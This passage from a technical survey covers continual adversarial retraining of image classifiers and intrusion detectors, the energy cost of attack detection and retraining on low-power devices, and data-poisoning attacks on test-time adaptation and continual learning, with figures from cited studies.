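To preserve defences against old attacks without storing their pictures, CAD keeps a prototype for each class under each attack. The prototype is the average of the features that the frozen layers compute for the examples. During an update, CAD mixes the old prototypes with the new examples, so the last layer continues to train on the old classes. The CIFAR-10 defence model has 640 features, so the prototypes for eight new attacks take up about 205 KB as 32-bit numbers, while the 800 pictures used to compute them would take up about 2.5 MB.

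Finally, a network with four layers looks at each incoming picture and decides how much weight to give each of the two large networks:

output = w₁ × original network + w₂ × defence model

Wang and colleagues train this small network to distinguish ordinary pictures from artificially perturbed ones, without using any particular attack. If it misclassifies an attacked picture as ordinary, CAD relies on the network that the attack was designed to fool.

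### How well CAD keeps up

On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, CAD classified 82 to 84 percent of attacked pictures correctly at each of nine stages. It also classified 88.1 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.8 percent for the original network alone. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 69 to 72 percent under attack and 78.8 percent on ordinary pictures. However, all nine attacks limited the perturbation by its L∞ norm, and most were closely related to PGD, which CAD had learned to defend against in the first stage.

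More varied attacks were harder for CAD to defend against. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used a sequence that included C&W, DeepFool and attacks that change only one or a few pixels. CAD's average accuracy over all the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5 percent at the first stage to 78.2 percent at the ninth. A version with plenty of examples and a separate defence model for each attack reached 95.2 percent at the end, so most of the loss came from having few examples and a single shared model.

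In a shorter test with four attacks, the full system ended with an average accuracy of 85.3 percent. Accuracy fell to 71.8 percent without the reserved space and to 78.5 percent without the prototypes. Removing the small weighting network did not change accuracy on attacked pictures but cut it on ordinary pictures from 95.8 to 55.9 percent, because the defence model had learned only from attacked pictures.

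Adapting CAD to four attacks also raised its average accuracy on four related but unseen ones, from 71.9 to 77.0 percent. Wang and colleagues then used artificial attacks to simulate a longer series of updates. Accuracy on the four unseen attacks reached about 80 percent after 10 updates, 86 percent after 20 and 89 percent after 30, and did not improve with another ten. They suggest that CAD could eventually handle new attacks without further updates. But the four test attacks again had L∞ budgets, so this plateau may not extend to stickers or to attacks that shift the contents of a picture.

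All of these results assume that attackers know the original network's architecture and training data but not that CAD exists. Every attack targets the original network, whose weights never change. Captured examples remain useful under this assumption because attackers never rerun the attack against the updated system, a step that Thakur and colleagues did take. An attacker who knew about CAD could attack both large networks and the weighting network together.

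CAD is also designed to run in the cloud, where its parts are easier to hide than on an edge device. Its CIFAR-10 version uses two copies of WideResNet-28-10, each with about 36 million weights, while the network in Ellis's camera has 20,595. The updates are small, since ten new outputs on 640 features need only 6,400 weights. A small device could easily receive them but would have no room for the rest of CAD.

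### When the defender can run the attack

A defender who has the new attack's algorithm can generate new adversarial examples against the current weights throughout retraining. Dai and colleagues call this approach continual robust training. The defender first trains a network to resist one attack, then briefly retrains it whenever they learn of another.

Even with unlimited examples of a new attack, the network loses earlier defences when it is retrained on that attack alone. Retraining the L2-trained CIFAR-10 network only on StAdv, which shifts the contents of a picture, cut its accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7 to 45.5 percent. Retraining next on L∞ attacks restored accuracy under L2 attacks to 70.5 percent, but accuracy under StAdv, which resembles L∞ less than L2 does, fell from 54.5 to 11.2 percent.

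Dai and colleagues reduce forgetting by limiting how far an attack can move the network's logits. Let h(x) be the logits for an ordinary picture x, and suppose two attacks turn the picture into x₁ and x₂. If the loss changes by at most M for each unit of distance between logits, the two losses differ by at most M‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖. By the triangle inequality, that distance is no greater than the distance from h(x₁) to h(x) plus the distance from h(x) to h(x₂). Averaging over n pictures gives their bound on the gap between the network's losses under the two attacks:

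L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × average of [max ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + max ‖h(x₂) − h(x)‖] + D

Each maximum is taken over every change the attack may make. D allows for the error from using a sample of pictures and shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the camera sees a cup, and its logits for the classes cup, pen and blank page are 2, 1 and 0.1. One attack moves them to 1.4, 1.8 and 0.1, a distance of 1.0, and another moves them to 2, 1.5 and 0.1, a distance of 0.5. The two distances add up to 1.5. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln(probability of the correct class), M is at most √2, so the losses under the two attacks can differ by at most 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. The actual losses are 1.02 and 0.56, a difference of only 0.45.

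The bound is therefore loose, and it limits only the gap between two attacks. A network that gave every picture the same logits would have no gap and would be useless. But the bound does suggest what to add to the training loss:

λ × average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

This penalty discourages large shifts in the logits under the attack used in training. It should also help against other attacks, because both distances appear in the bound. Dai and colleagues estimate the maximum with a single gradient step to save time.

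They tested the penalty on L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks, introduced in that order. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly after the last update. "Worst of four" counts a picture only if the network withstood all four attacks on it. In the rows with a penalty, the initial training also used it.

| Attacks used in each update | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Worst of four | Hours for last update |
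|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| One known attack per batch | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| Most harmful known attack for each picture | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 8.5 |

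The method in the third and fourth rows chooses an attack more often when the network currently does badly against it. Bringing back old attacks in this way helped more than the penalty did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. A defender who has the attack algorithms doesn't need to store any attacked pictures, because the algorithms can make new ones.

Initial training and three updates with the penalty took 26.9 hours in total. Training a new network from scratch on the most harmful of the four attacks for each picture took 61.1 hours. Its accuracy against the worst of the four was 37.4 percent, slightly higher than the 34.9 percent from updating. On two other sets of pictures, Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch gave better results overall. They also tried replacing the worst-case search in the penalty with random noise, which takes less computation.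 This helped in the initial training but often did harm during updates.

### Pseudo-replay without the old data

Developers sometimes no longer have the old attacks or are not allowed to keep the data. For these cases, *Defense without Forgetting* proposes pseudo-replay, which uses the previous version of the network as a teacher. The new version trains on the new attack and must also match the teacher's output probabilities on altered copies of the newly attacked images.

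The method, called AIR, makes two kinds of copies. For the first kind, it adds random noise to an attacked picture and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. This disrupts the attack while leaving the object recognisable. For the second, it blends two attacked pictures, with 30 to 70 percent of the blend coming from each. If the old network gives a blend of a cup and a pen probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the new one should give about the same. The full loss is

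L = L_new + λ₁(K_noise + K_blend) + λ₂R

L_new is the standard adversarial training loss for the new attack. Each K measures how much the two versions' probabilities differ on one kind of copy, and R penalises the new version for treating an attacked picture and its noisy copy differently. Old and new attacks both produce pictures close to the same ordinary ones, so keeping the two versions in agreement near those ordinary pictures should preserve some of the resistance to old attacks.

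In one test on CIFAR-10, the network learned to resist PGD and then FGSM, both with a budget of 8/255. Plain retraining on FGSM, the weaker attack, still left only 17.1 percent accuracy under PGD. Pseudo-replay left 43.0 percent, about the same as the 42.6 percent from training on both attacks together. However, accuracy under FGSM was lower with pseudo-replay, at 52.3 percent instead of 60.2 percent.

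After learning to resist PGD, the network was retrained on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Its accuracy under PGD fell to 15.2 percent without pseudo-replay and 41.2 percent with it. A camera that mostly flags ordinary pictures by mistake could therefore lose much of its resistance if it is retrained on those false alarms alone, even with correct labels.

AIR must keep a copy of the old network during training, and it still needs the new attack's algorithm to compute L_new. Its experiments used large networks and at most three tasks in a row. *SHIELD* (2025) criticises them for this and questions whether the method would work over longer sequences. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also finds that resistance to old attacks fades. It proposes a shared set of small specialist networks, plus a growing number of routers that choose how to combine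 them. The extra routers would use more memory with each new attack.

### New kinds of attack in network traffic

Retraining has had better results in intrusion detection, but the problem there is different. An image classifier has to keep labelling a cup as "cup" when an attacker puts a sticker on it, and the attacker can keep changing the sticker. An intrusion detector has to learn to label a new kind of traffic as an attack, and that traffic may look much the same the next time. A flood of malicious messages, for example, has to contain many messages to work. Intruders can also disguise their traffic, but most of these experiments do not test that.

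In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection for Evolving RPL IoT Attacks Using Incremental Learning*, Bas, Kaya and colleagues (2025) simulated three attacks on RPL, a protocol that low-power devices use to pass messages through a network. In a hello flood, a device sends its neighbours large numbers of hello messages. In a decreased-rank attack, it falsely reports being closer to the centre of the network so that others send their traffic through it. In a version-number attack, it falsely announces a new version of the network, which forces other devices to rebuild their routes.

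They trained five types of model on two of the attacks, tested them on the third and then updated them with examples of that attack. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five types. For the last column, they trained models on only the third attack and normal traffic.

| New attack | Before update | After update | Trained on this attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello flood | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
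| Decreased rank | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Version number | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Updating the models helped a great deal with only one of the three attacks. They recognised hello floods without having seen any, but never learned to recognise decreased-rank attacks well, even when trained on those alone. This is probably because the measurements, such as per-second message counts and packet lengths, contain too little information about decreased-rank attacks.

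Bas and colleagues found little forgetting, and some models improved on the older attacks. The longest update was about 72 percent faster than the longest full retraining. Their method adds an output class for each new attack, but the models in their experiments only distinguished malicious from normal traffic. This two-class task makes forgetting less likely because old and new attacks have the same correct label.

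Forgetting can be far worse when each attack has its own class. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a network on several kinds of attack in four stages, with normal traffic only in the first. After the last stage, overall accuracy was 0.5 percent with plain retraining, 3.2 percent when they protected the weights that mattered most for earlier stages, and 7.0 percent when they trained the network to match the old network's outputs on new data. It was 99.9 percent when they stored examples from every class, including normal traffic, and replayed them in equal numbers.

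The collapse seems to happen mainly because the network forgets normal traffic, the largest class. A network can stop recognising a class that is missing from its training data. Ariffin and colleagues found that including a small amount of normal traffic in every update reduced forgetting. The three-class camera could keep a few hundred ordinary pictures on its memory card for the same purpose.

### ML Defender's planned retraining loop

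*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (Isidoro Román, 2026) describes an open-source intrusion detector for hospitals, schools and other organisations with little money for security. It is meant to run on a computer that costs 150 to 200 dollars. The software captures network traffic, classifies it and blocks the sources of attacks. An operator can replace the classifier without rebuilding the rest, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the new version.

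These parts exist, although Isidoro Román tested them on a simulated computer rather than the intended hardware. The classifier would need retraining because, in one test, it detected 98.2 percent of attacks of the kinds in its training data but only 2.4 percent on a day that contained entirely new kinds. Lowering the threshold as far as the test allowed raised the detection rate for that day to 55.9 percent but produced about 4,500 false alarms an hour. Most of the missed attacks came from a tool called DoS Hulk, which overloads websites with requests that resemble ordinary heavy traffic.

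The proposed remedy, the Adversarial Capture-Retrain Loop, has not been built yet. In the plan, an AI agent attacks the network, ML Defender records the traffic, and the classifier is retrained on the recordings. Each new version would then be tested on later traffic that was not in its training data and on a fixed set of examples. A related plan for sharing data between sites would block any version that did more than 2 percent worse on the fixed set. A similar rule could protect the three-class camera from forgetting, if its fixed set included attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones.

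Because the defender would control the attacking agent, the recordings would be correctly labelled, and the agent could attack each new version of the network. The defender would then have an attack algorithm as well as captured examples, but only for attacks the agent can produce.

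## What detection and retraining cost on a low-power chip

A detector runs all day, even if nobody attacks the device, while a retraining run lasts minutes or hours. Detection can therefore use much more energy than training over a full cycle of detection and retraining. People also have to check the flagged inputs, and their time may cost more than the energy.

Ellis trained the three-class camera's network on the board with about 90 pictures, going through them 20 times. The run took 9 minutes and used a measured 0.07 watt-hours (252 joules). Training on such a chip is slow, but it draws about as much power as classifying.

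### The energy that detection uses every day

The table shows the estimated energy three detectors would use in a day if the camera classified one picture a second. The camera itself uses about 10.8 watt-hours a day.

| Detector | Energy a day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RobustEdge, all three layers | 0.05 Wh | measurements on a Raspberry Pi 4 |
| AdvScan with a one-ohm shunt | at least 0.46 Wh | calculated from the camera's current and AdvScan's analysis time |
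| TERMon | 3.6 Wh | power estimate from FPGA design tools |

The RobustEdge figure covers only the 1.3 milliseconds the detector needs for each picture, not the power a Raspberry Pi draws between pictures. The AdvScan figure leaves out the converter that samples the voltage. Paul and Zuzak judge AdvScan's efficiency by the number of power measurements it needs, not by its energy use.

TERMon would add a third to the camera's energy use, assuming the FPGA stays on all day. Switching activity accounts for less than a third of its power, so it would use most of this energy even if no pictures arrived. Turning the FPGA off between pictures could save a lot of energy.

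### Defences on a neuromorphic chip

Neuromorphic chips use less energy when their inputs change little, because their networks exchange short signals called spikes and a unit computes only when a spike arrives. In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) measured how much energy defences use on one such chip, the Akida AKD1000. The chip ran a network for detecting faults in simulated sensor readings from a lunar rover. The attacks, which used PGD or shifted the spikes by up to 3 milliseconds, were meant to make the network classify a fault as normal.

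Kaczmarek added three defences one after another. The input encoding represents each input as probabilities over possible spike patterns, so a small shift in timing has only a small effect. Adaptive thresholds make a unit harder to trigger just after it fires, which suppresses sudden bursts. Gated learning slows changes to connections whose weights have been fluctuating.

| Defences | PGD attacks that succeed | Timing attacks that succeed | Energy per classification |
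|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ |
| Input encoding | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ |
| Encoding and thresholds | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ |
| All three | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ |

The network used 6 percent less energy with the full defence than with no defence, because it produced fewer spikes. The energy figures cover only the chip, not the separate computer that did the extra work of encoding the input. PGD had to use an approximate gradient, as is usual for spiking networks, so an attack designed around these defences might succeed more often.

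The saving is only about 0.3 joules a day at one classification per second. The benchmark does not cover retraining, and the defences do not flag attacks for anyone to label.

### Keeping or discarding flagged pictures

Moitra and colleagues estimate that RobustEdge saves about 70 joules of transmission energy by withholding flagged pictures. At 6.7 millijoules per picture, saving that much requires withholding roughly 10,000 attacked pictures. This would take almost three years for a camera that receives ten attacked pictures a day.

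In return, the network's makers lose every picture they could have added to the labelled attack set. They would still receive the attacks the detector missed, but unlabelled and mixed in with ordinary pictures.

The three-class camera classifies pictures itself, so it would need to send only the flagged ones. Its pictures are four times as large as those in Moitra and colleagues' test, so sending one would take about 27 millijoules if the energy grows in proportion to size. Uploading the roughly 890 pictures TERMon flags each day would then use 24 joules, less than 0.1 percent of the camera's daily energy. The camera could also save the flagged pictures to its memory card until somebody is ready to label them. Two months of them would take up about 680 MB of the card, which can hold up to 32 GB.

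### Why adversarial fine-tuning takes so long

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on new data. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured how much longer fine-tuning takes with adversarial training. They used an NVIDIA A100 data-centre processor to fine-tune a Swin transformer, a large image network, on the Caltech256 photograph dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, while adversarial fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.50 hours, about six times as long.

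Most of the extra time went into generating the attacks. Training on an ordinary picture takes about three equal rounds of multiplication, one to classify it and two in the backward pass. A PGD step takes two, because it doesn't update the weights. Seven steps therefore take 14 rounds, and training on the result takes another three.

Updating only the last layer makes ordinary fine-tuning much faster, because the computer can skip nearly all of the backward pass. It helps far less in adversarial fine-tuning, because every PGD step still needs a backward pass through the whole network. The table compares the measured times with this count of rounds, which is a rough calculation and not part of the study.

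| Fine-tuning method | Weights updated | Rounds per picture | Measured hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all | 3 | 2.26 |
| Ordinary | last layer | 1 | 0.71 |
| Seven-step PGD | all | 17 | 13.50 |
| Seven-step PGD | last layer | 15 | 11.98 |
| FGSM | all | 5 | 3.85 |
| FGSM | last layer | 3 | 2.32 |

Updating only the last layer cut the time for ordinary fine-tuning by 69 percent, but the time for fine-tuning with PGD by only 11 percent. It can also make the network less robust. On CIFAR-10, networks fine-tuned with PGD at a budget of 8/255 classified 60.1 percent of attacked pictures correctly when all the weights were updated, and 35.2 percent when only the last layer was. On photographs of dog breeds, updating only the last layer did better, with 34.2 percent against 24.5 percent for updating all the weights.

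Replacing PGD with FGSM, which takes a single step, saves much more time. Across five image datasets, FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD, but accuracy under PGD attacks was on average 1.39 percentage points lower at a budget of 8/255 and 0.39 points lower at 4/255.

This result is surprising because FGSM often fails when researchers use it to train a network from scratch. The network can suddenly lose almost all its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi avoided this at the usual budgets, but they started from networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet. At a budget of 16/255, catastrophic overfitting still occurred when they updated all the weights. Makers of a small camera network would need their own robust network to start from before they could rely on FGSM.

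If the same ratios held on Ellis's board, seven-step PGD would lengthen the 9-minute run to about 51 minutes and raise its energy use from 0.07 to 0.4 watt-hours. FGSM would take about 15 minutes and use 0.12 watt-hours. These estimates are based on counting multiplications, which can be misleading on small chips. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (Millar, Haddadi and Madhavapeddy, 2025) reports that only 10 percent of GoogLeNet's energy goes into computation and the rest into moving data. Fetching a number from distant memory can take 10 to 100 times as much energy as calculating with it.

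Measurements on the intended chip are therefore more reliable. *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers* (2026) measured each layer separately by putting a microcontroller to sleep between layers. It also measured external memory reads and writes of 10 to 300 KB, and used these data to build models that predict the energy of both inference and training.

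### Training only part of the network

Most methods for training on small devices leave much of the network unchanged. One common approach trains only the classifier at the end and freezes the backbone, which turns a picture into features.

In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026) ran the frozen backbone in 8-bit integers on a Hailo-8L accelerator and trained the last layer in floating point on a Raspberry Pi 5. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, each training image took 6.0 milliseconds and 39 millijoules, compared with 93 milliseconds and 526 millijoules on the Raspberry Pi alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 64.6 and 64.7 percent. But with the FastViT network, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 50.2 percent because the 8-bit version distorted the features.

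Sparse updates train selected layers anywhere in the network. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a method that chooses the layers whose training improves accuracy most within a memory limit. The method needs about 138 KB of extra memory, while updating the last few layers needs 3.6 times as much.

Nadalini, Rusci and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs*, measured sparse updates on a GAP9, a microcontroller with ten cores. Their network has 107,000 weights and uses a single picture to estimate how far away objects are. When the device enters a new place, a small depth sensor switches on and provides the labels. Collecting 3,035 pictures took 3.4 minutes and 79.5 joules. One pass of training on them took 14.4 minutes and 125.4 joules. The root-mean-square error fell from 4.9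 to 0.6 metres.

This update changed 30 percent of the weights and needed 1.2 MB of memory, less than half as much as a full update. It also used 40 percent less energy than the full update, which used 210.3 joules per pass. Stopping after one pass saved far more, since 120 passes of the full update would have taken 66 hours and used 25 kilojoules. Each training picture took 41 millijoules, compared with about 140 on Ellis's board, although the GAP9's network has five times as many weights. The GAP9 uses 16-bit numbers and runs several cores at once.

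*LifeLearner* (Kwon, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) uses compressed replay to address catastrophic forgetting. It freezes the backbone and stores the backbone's output for each old example instead of the picture. During later training, the device can feed these stored features straight into the classifier.

More than 90 percent of the stored values are zero, so they compress well. Suppose the backbone outputs 1,000 values, of which 100 are not zero. At 32 bits each, the 1,000 values take up 4,000 bytes. LifeLearner uses one bit per value to mark which are zero, for a total of 125 bytes. It then divides the 100 nonzero values into short groups and replaces each group with a one-byte reference to a similar group in a fixed list. With groups of eight, the references add 13 bytes, bringing the total to 138 bytes, about 1/29 of the original size.

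Kwon and colleagues ran a small version on an STM32H747 microcontroller. Learning one new class from ten examples took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds and 195 to 282 millijoules. The system used at most 281 KB of working memory. After learning ten classes from CIFAR-100, it classified 39.3 percent of test images correctly, compared with 17.6 percent for a similar system without replay.

None of these three teams tested their retrained networks against attacks. Their methods would suit retraining on captured pictures, but Thakur and colleagues showed that this approach has limits. Generating new attacks for retraining would undo most of these methods' savings.

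PGD propagates the error back through the whole network to the input picture. Piechocki and colleagues save energy by running the backbone on an accelerator that cannot compute gradients, so the error cannot pass through it. To run seven-step PGD, the Raspberry Pi would need its own floating-point copy of the backbone. If propagating the error back takes as much time and energy as classifying, each picture would take about 1.3 seconds and 7 joules, nearly 200 times the energy of training the last layer with the accelerator. LifeLearner's microcontroller version has the same problem because its backbone runs on software that supports only inference.

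Sparse updates would also lose most of their advantage. If a full update on the GAP9 consists of three equal rounds, each round uses about 70 joules for all 3,035 pictures. Seven-step PGD would add 14 rounds, or 981 joules, to either kind of update. The total would be about 1,107 joules with the sparse update and 1,192 with the full one, so the sparse update would save 7 percent instead of 40.

### How long it takes to collect 100 attacks

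Before anyone can retrain the network on new attacks, the camera has to catch enough of them. If it meets a attacks a day, and the detector has detection rate d, then collecting m attacks takes

days = m / (a × d)

false flags to review = days × false flags a day

Wang and colleagues gave their defence 100 labelled examples of each new CIFAR-10 attack, so m = 100 is a reasonable target. The table assumes ten attacks among 86,400 pictures a day, and five seconds to review each flagged picture. Feature squeezing appears twice, once with a strict threshold and once with a loose one.

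| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Days | False flags | Review time | Attacks missed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERMon | 16.1% | 1.03% | 62 | 55,300 | 77 hours | 521 |
| Feature squeezing, strict | 62% | 1.28% | 16 | 17,800 | 25 hours | 61 |
| Feature squeezing, loose | 84.5% | 5% | 12 | 51,100 | 71 hours | 18 |
| AdvScan | 99.98% | 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 9 minutes | 0 |

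These rates come from different networks and attacks, so the table illustrates the model and does not rank the detectors. The delay depends only on the detection rate, while the number of false flags per attack depends on the false-positive rate divided by the detection rate. Loosening feature squeezing's threshold shortens the delay by four days but nearly triples the review time. The looser threshold makes sense if 43 more attacks in those two weeks would do more harm than 46 hours of reviewing.

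Reviewing only some of the flags makes the wait longer. A reviewer who checked 20 of TERMon's flags a day, chosen at random, would need more than seven years to find 100 attacks. Retraining on fewer attacks helps more. At ten examples per class, the three-class camera needs 30 attacks, which TERMon would collect in 19 days, along with about 16,600 false flags.

If AdvScan's false-positive rate were 0.047 percent, the reviewer would see about 400 false flags in ten days and need a little over half an hour to check them. A lower attack rate would have a larger effect. At one attack a day, AdvScan would need 100 days, and TERMon would need 621 days and produce 553,000 false flags.

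### The energy of one full cycle

Suppose the camera collects 100 attacked pictures, then retrains on them and its 90 ordinary ones using seven-step PGD. The makers then test the new network on 1,000 pictures with ten-step PGD and rebuild the detector's baseline. The table gives the energy in watt-hours if the camera does all of this itself. All the figures except TERMon's power are scaled from measurements on real hardware.

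| Step | With TERMon | With AdvScan |
|---|---|---|
| Detection while collecting | 225 | at least 4.6 |
| Uploading all flags for labelling | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Training | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Testing against PGD | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rebuilding the detector's baseline | 1.0 | 0.006 |

Detection uses most of the energy in both columns, and with TERMon it uses about 80 times as much as all the other steps combined. A detector that caught attacks sooner or drew less power would therefore reduce the total considerably, while a better training method would hardly change it.

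Testing takes more energy than the roughly 0.15 watt-hours that ordinary training on the same 190 pictures would use, because a ten-step attack takes about 20 rounds of multiplication and classifying the result takes one more. Testing on ordinary pictures alone would use a twentieth as much energy, but it would not show whether the network had become easier to attack.

The baselines differ because Sateesan and Dushku fitted TERMon's ranges on 50,000 pictures, while AdvScan needs 303 pictures for three classes. Running 50,000 pictures through the new network would take the camera 2.2 hours. Confirming AdvScan's intended false-positive rate on about 300,000 ordinary pictures would use another 6 watt-hours, more than everything else in the AdvScan column.

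Training would take about 1.8 hours and testing nearly an hour. Ellis's firmware has separate modes for training and classifying, so the camera would be out of service during this time.

### Where to retrain

Retraining on the device keeps pictures private only if the labelling also happens there. If a reviewer elsewhere has to see the flagged pictures, the camera has already uploaded them, and training in the cloud uses almost no more of its energy. Sending the 109 pictures AdvScan flagged and receiving 82 KB of new weights would take roughly 3 joules, not counting the energy to connect to WiFi. Adversarial training on the board would take about 3,000 joules.

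| Place | Example | Measured cost | New attacks during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Ellis's board | 9 minutes for 90 pictures, 20 passes | possible, but about six times slower |
| Gateway | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-8L | 39 mJ per picture for the last layer | only with a second copy of the backbone |
| Cloud | A100 processor | 13.5 hours for a Swin transformer | yes |
| Several devices | Jetson AGX Orin with Lorica | 800 seconds per pass for a medium-sized network | yes |

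A gateway is a larger computer in the same building, like the board that CITADEL uses. It can run on mains power, and the pictures do not have to leave the building. But a gateway that serves one home is exposed only to attacks on that home.

The cloud has enough computing power for PGD and thorough testing, and one training run can serve every camera of the same model. Nadalini and colleagues list the A100's power as 250 watts, so a 13.5-hour run uses about 3.4 kilowatt-hours. That much energy would run the three-class camera for about 310 days. But the camera's network is far smaller than a Swin transformer and would take much less energy to train.

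Pooling flags from many cameras also shortens the wait. If the same attack hits each of 100 cameras ten times a day, TERMon would collect 100 examples in about 15 hours, instead of the 62 days it would need with one camera. Reviewers would still have to check about 55,000 false flags, and keeping up would take at least six people working without a break.

In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only weights to a server, which combines them. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for adversarial training. It freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. The devices share these matrices, but each keeps its own final classifier, which can adapt to the inputs that device usually receives.

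For ViT-B, a medium-sized image transformer, fine-tuning with such matrices trains about 1 million weights instead of 85 million. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful board used in cars, Lorica reduced the upload time from 13.8 to 0.7 seconds. One pass through the data still took 800 seconds, down from 1,130, because the device had to run PGD through the whole network. The full schedule of 50 rounds with five passes each would take about 56 hours on one board.

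Qi and colleagues measured these times on real devices, but measured accuracy by simulating 15 devices on data-centre processors. On CIFAR-10, the networks correctly classified 60.8 percent of ordinary pictures and 57.5 percent of PGD-attacked ones. Even the smallest network needed 0.63 GB of memory for training, about 80 times what Ellis's board has.

Each device in Lorica makes its own PGD attacks from correctly labelled ordinary pictures. The system therefore spreads resistance to attacks that its designers can already run. Before it could spread resistance to a new sticker, at least one device owner would have to find and label pictures of that sticker.

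## How attackers can exploit the retraining

Retraining on flagged inputs lets outsiders choose some of the training data. Using this to corrupt a network is called poisoning. In the full-cycle example for the three-class camera, attackers made 100 of the 190 training pictures. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, warn that existing defences may tolerate poisoning of only about 0.1 percent of the data.

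The 100 attacked pictures help the network as long as their labels are right. An attacker can get wrong labels into the set by using pictures that also fool the labelling model. Poisoning can also work when every label is correct. If the attacker makes the detector flag hundreds of ordinary pictures, the makers may end up retraining mostly on those, which can weaken the network's resistance to attacks.

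### Poisoning networks that adapt without labels

Many poisoning experiments involve test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, without anyone reviewing them first.

Many of these methods recalculate the averages that the network uses to rescale its activations. Suppose four pictures produce the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 in one unit. The average is 2, so the fourth picture's value is above average. If an attacker adds a fifth picture with a value of 12, the average rises to 4 and the fourth picture's value is now below average, although nobody altered that picture.

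*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested six such methods on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar flaws. Each batch held 200 pictures, and the attacker tried to force a chosen wrong answer for one picture the attacker had not altered. With ten malicious pictures in the batch, this worked in 92.8 to 99.5 percent of trials, depending on the method. A stealthier attack on CIFAR-10, using 40 malicious pictures, succeeded more than 75 percent of the time and lowered accuracy on the other pictures by only about 2 percent.

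That attacker knew the network's current weights and could see the whole batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tested an attacker with neither advantage. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their network had an error rate of 43.8 percent without adaptation. TENT, a simple method that adjusts the network to make its answers more confident, lowered this to 19.7 percent, but poisoning raised it to 73.9 percent. Two more cautious methods, CoTTA and ROID, had error rates of about 16 percent without poisoning and at most 21 percent with it.

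Su and colleagues then added safeguards to the simple method one after another. The table shows the resulting error rates under two kinds of poisoning.

| Safeguards | Poisoned inputs with uncertain answers | Poisoned inputs with confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain inputs | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also compare answers for altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the weights over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

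Averaging also slows useful learning. The average kept 99.9 percent of its previous value at each update, so it would need 693 updates to move halfway towards a fixed set of new weights.

These safeguards work less well against a selective attack. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) fed networks poisoned pictures that made them give a chosen wrong answer only to pictures with a certain mark, such as a small patch. This worked for 67 to 97 percent of marked pictures, while the mix of answers to other pictures stayed close to normal. Skipping uncertain inputs did not help, because the poisoned pictures produced confident answers. Averaging the weights cut the success rate to about 13 percent, but a simple change to the attack raised it to about 41 percent. The attack requires the poisoned and marked pictures to be in the same batch,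 so a server shared by many users is more exposed than a camera that adapts alone.

The damage may not last. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that poisoned networks recover, though perhaps too late to prevent an accident.

### Poisoning a series of updates

The camera's makers would retrain in rounds, so they could inspect each update. Hu and Duan (2026) designed a check for this situation in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A large change in the weights could come from poisoned data or from good data repairing earlier damage, so the check calculates a score from the last two updates that removes the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the system restores the weights from before both updates.

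In one experiment, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were each split into 100 training rounds, ten of which were chosen at random and poisoned. The check detected all ten attacks on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the network stayed about as accurate as an unattacked network. Accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the poisoning on CIFAR-100.

The check stores matrices whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. For the three-class camera's 20,595 weights, they would take up about 5 GB. A simplified version that keeps only the diagonals would need about 0.4 MB.

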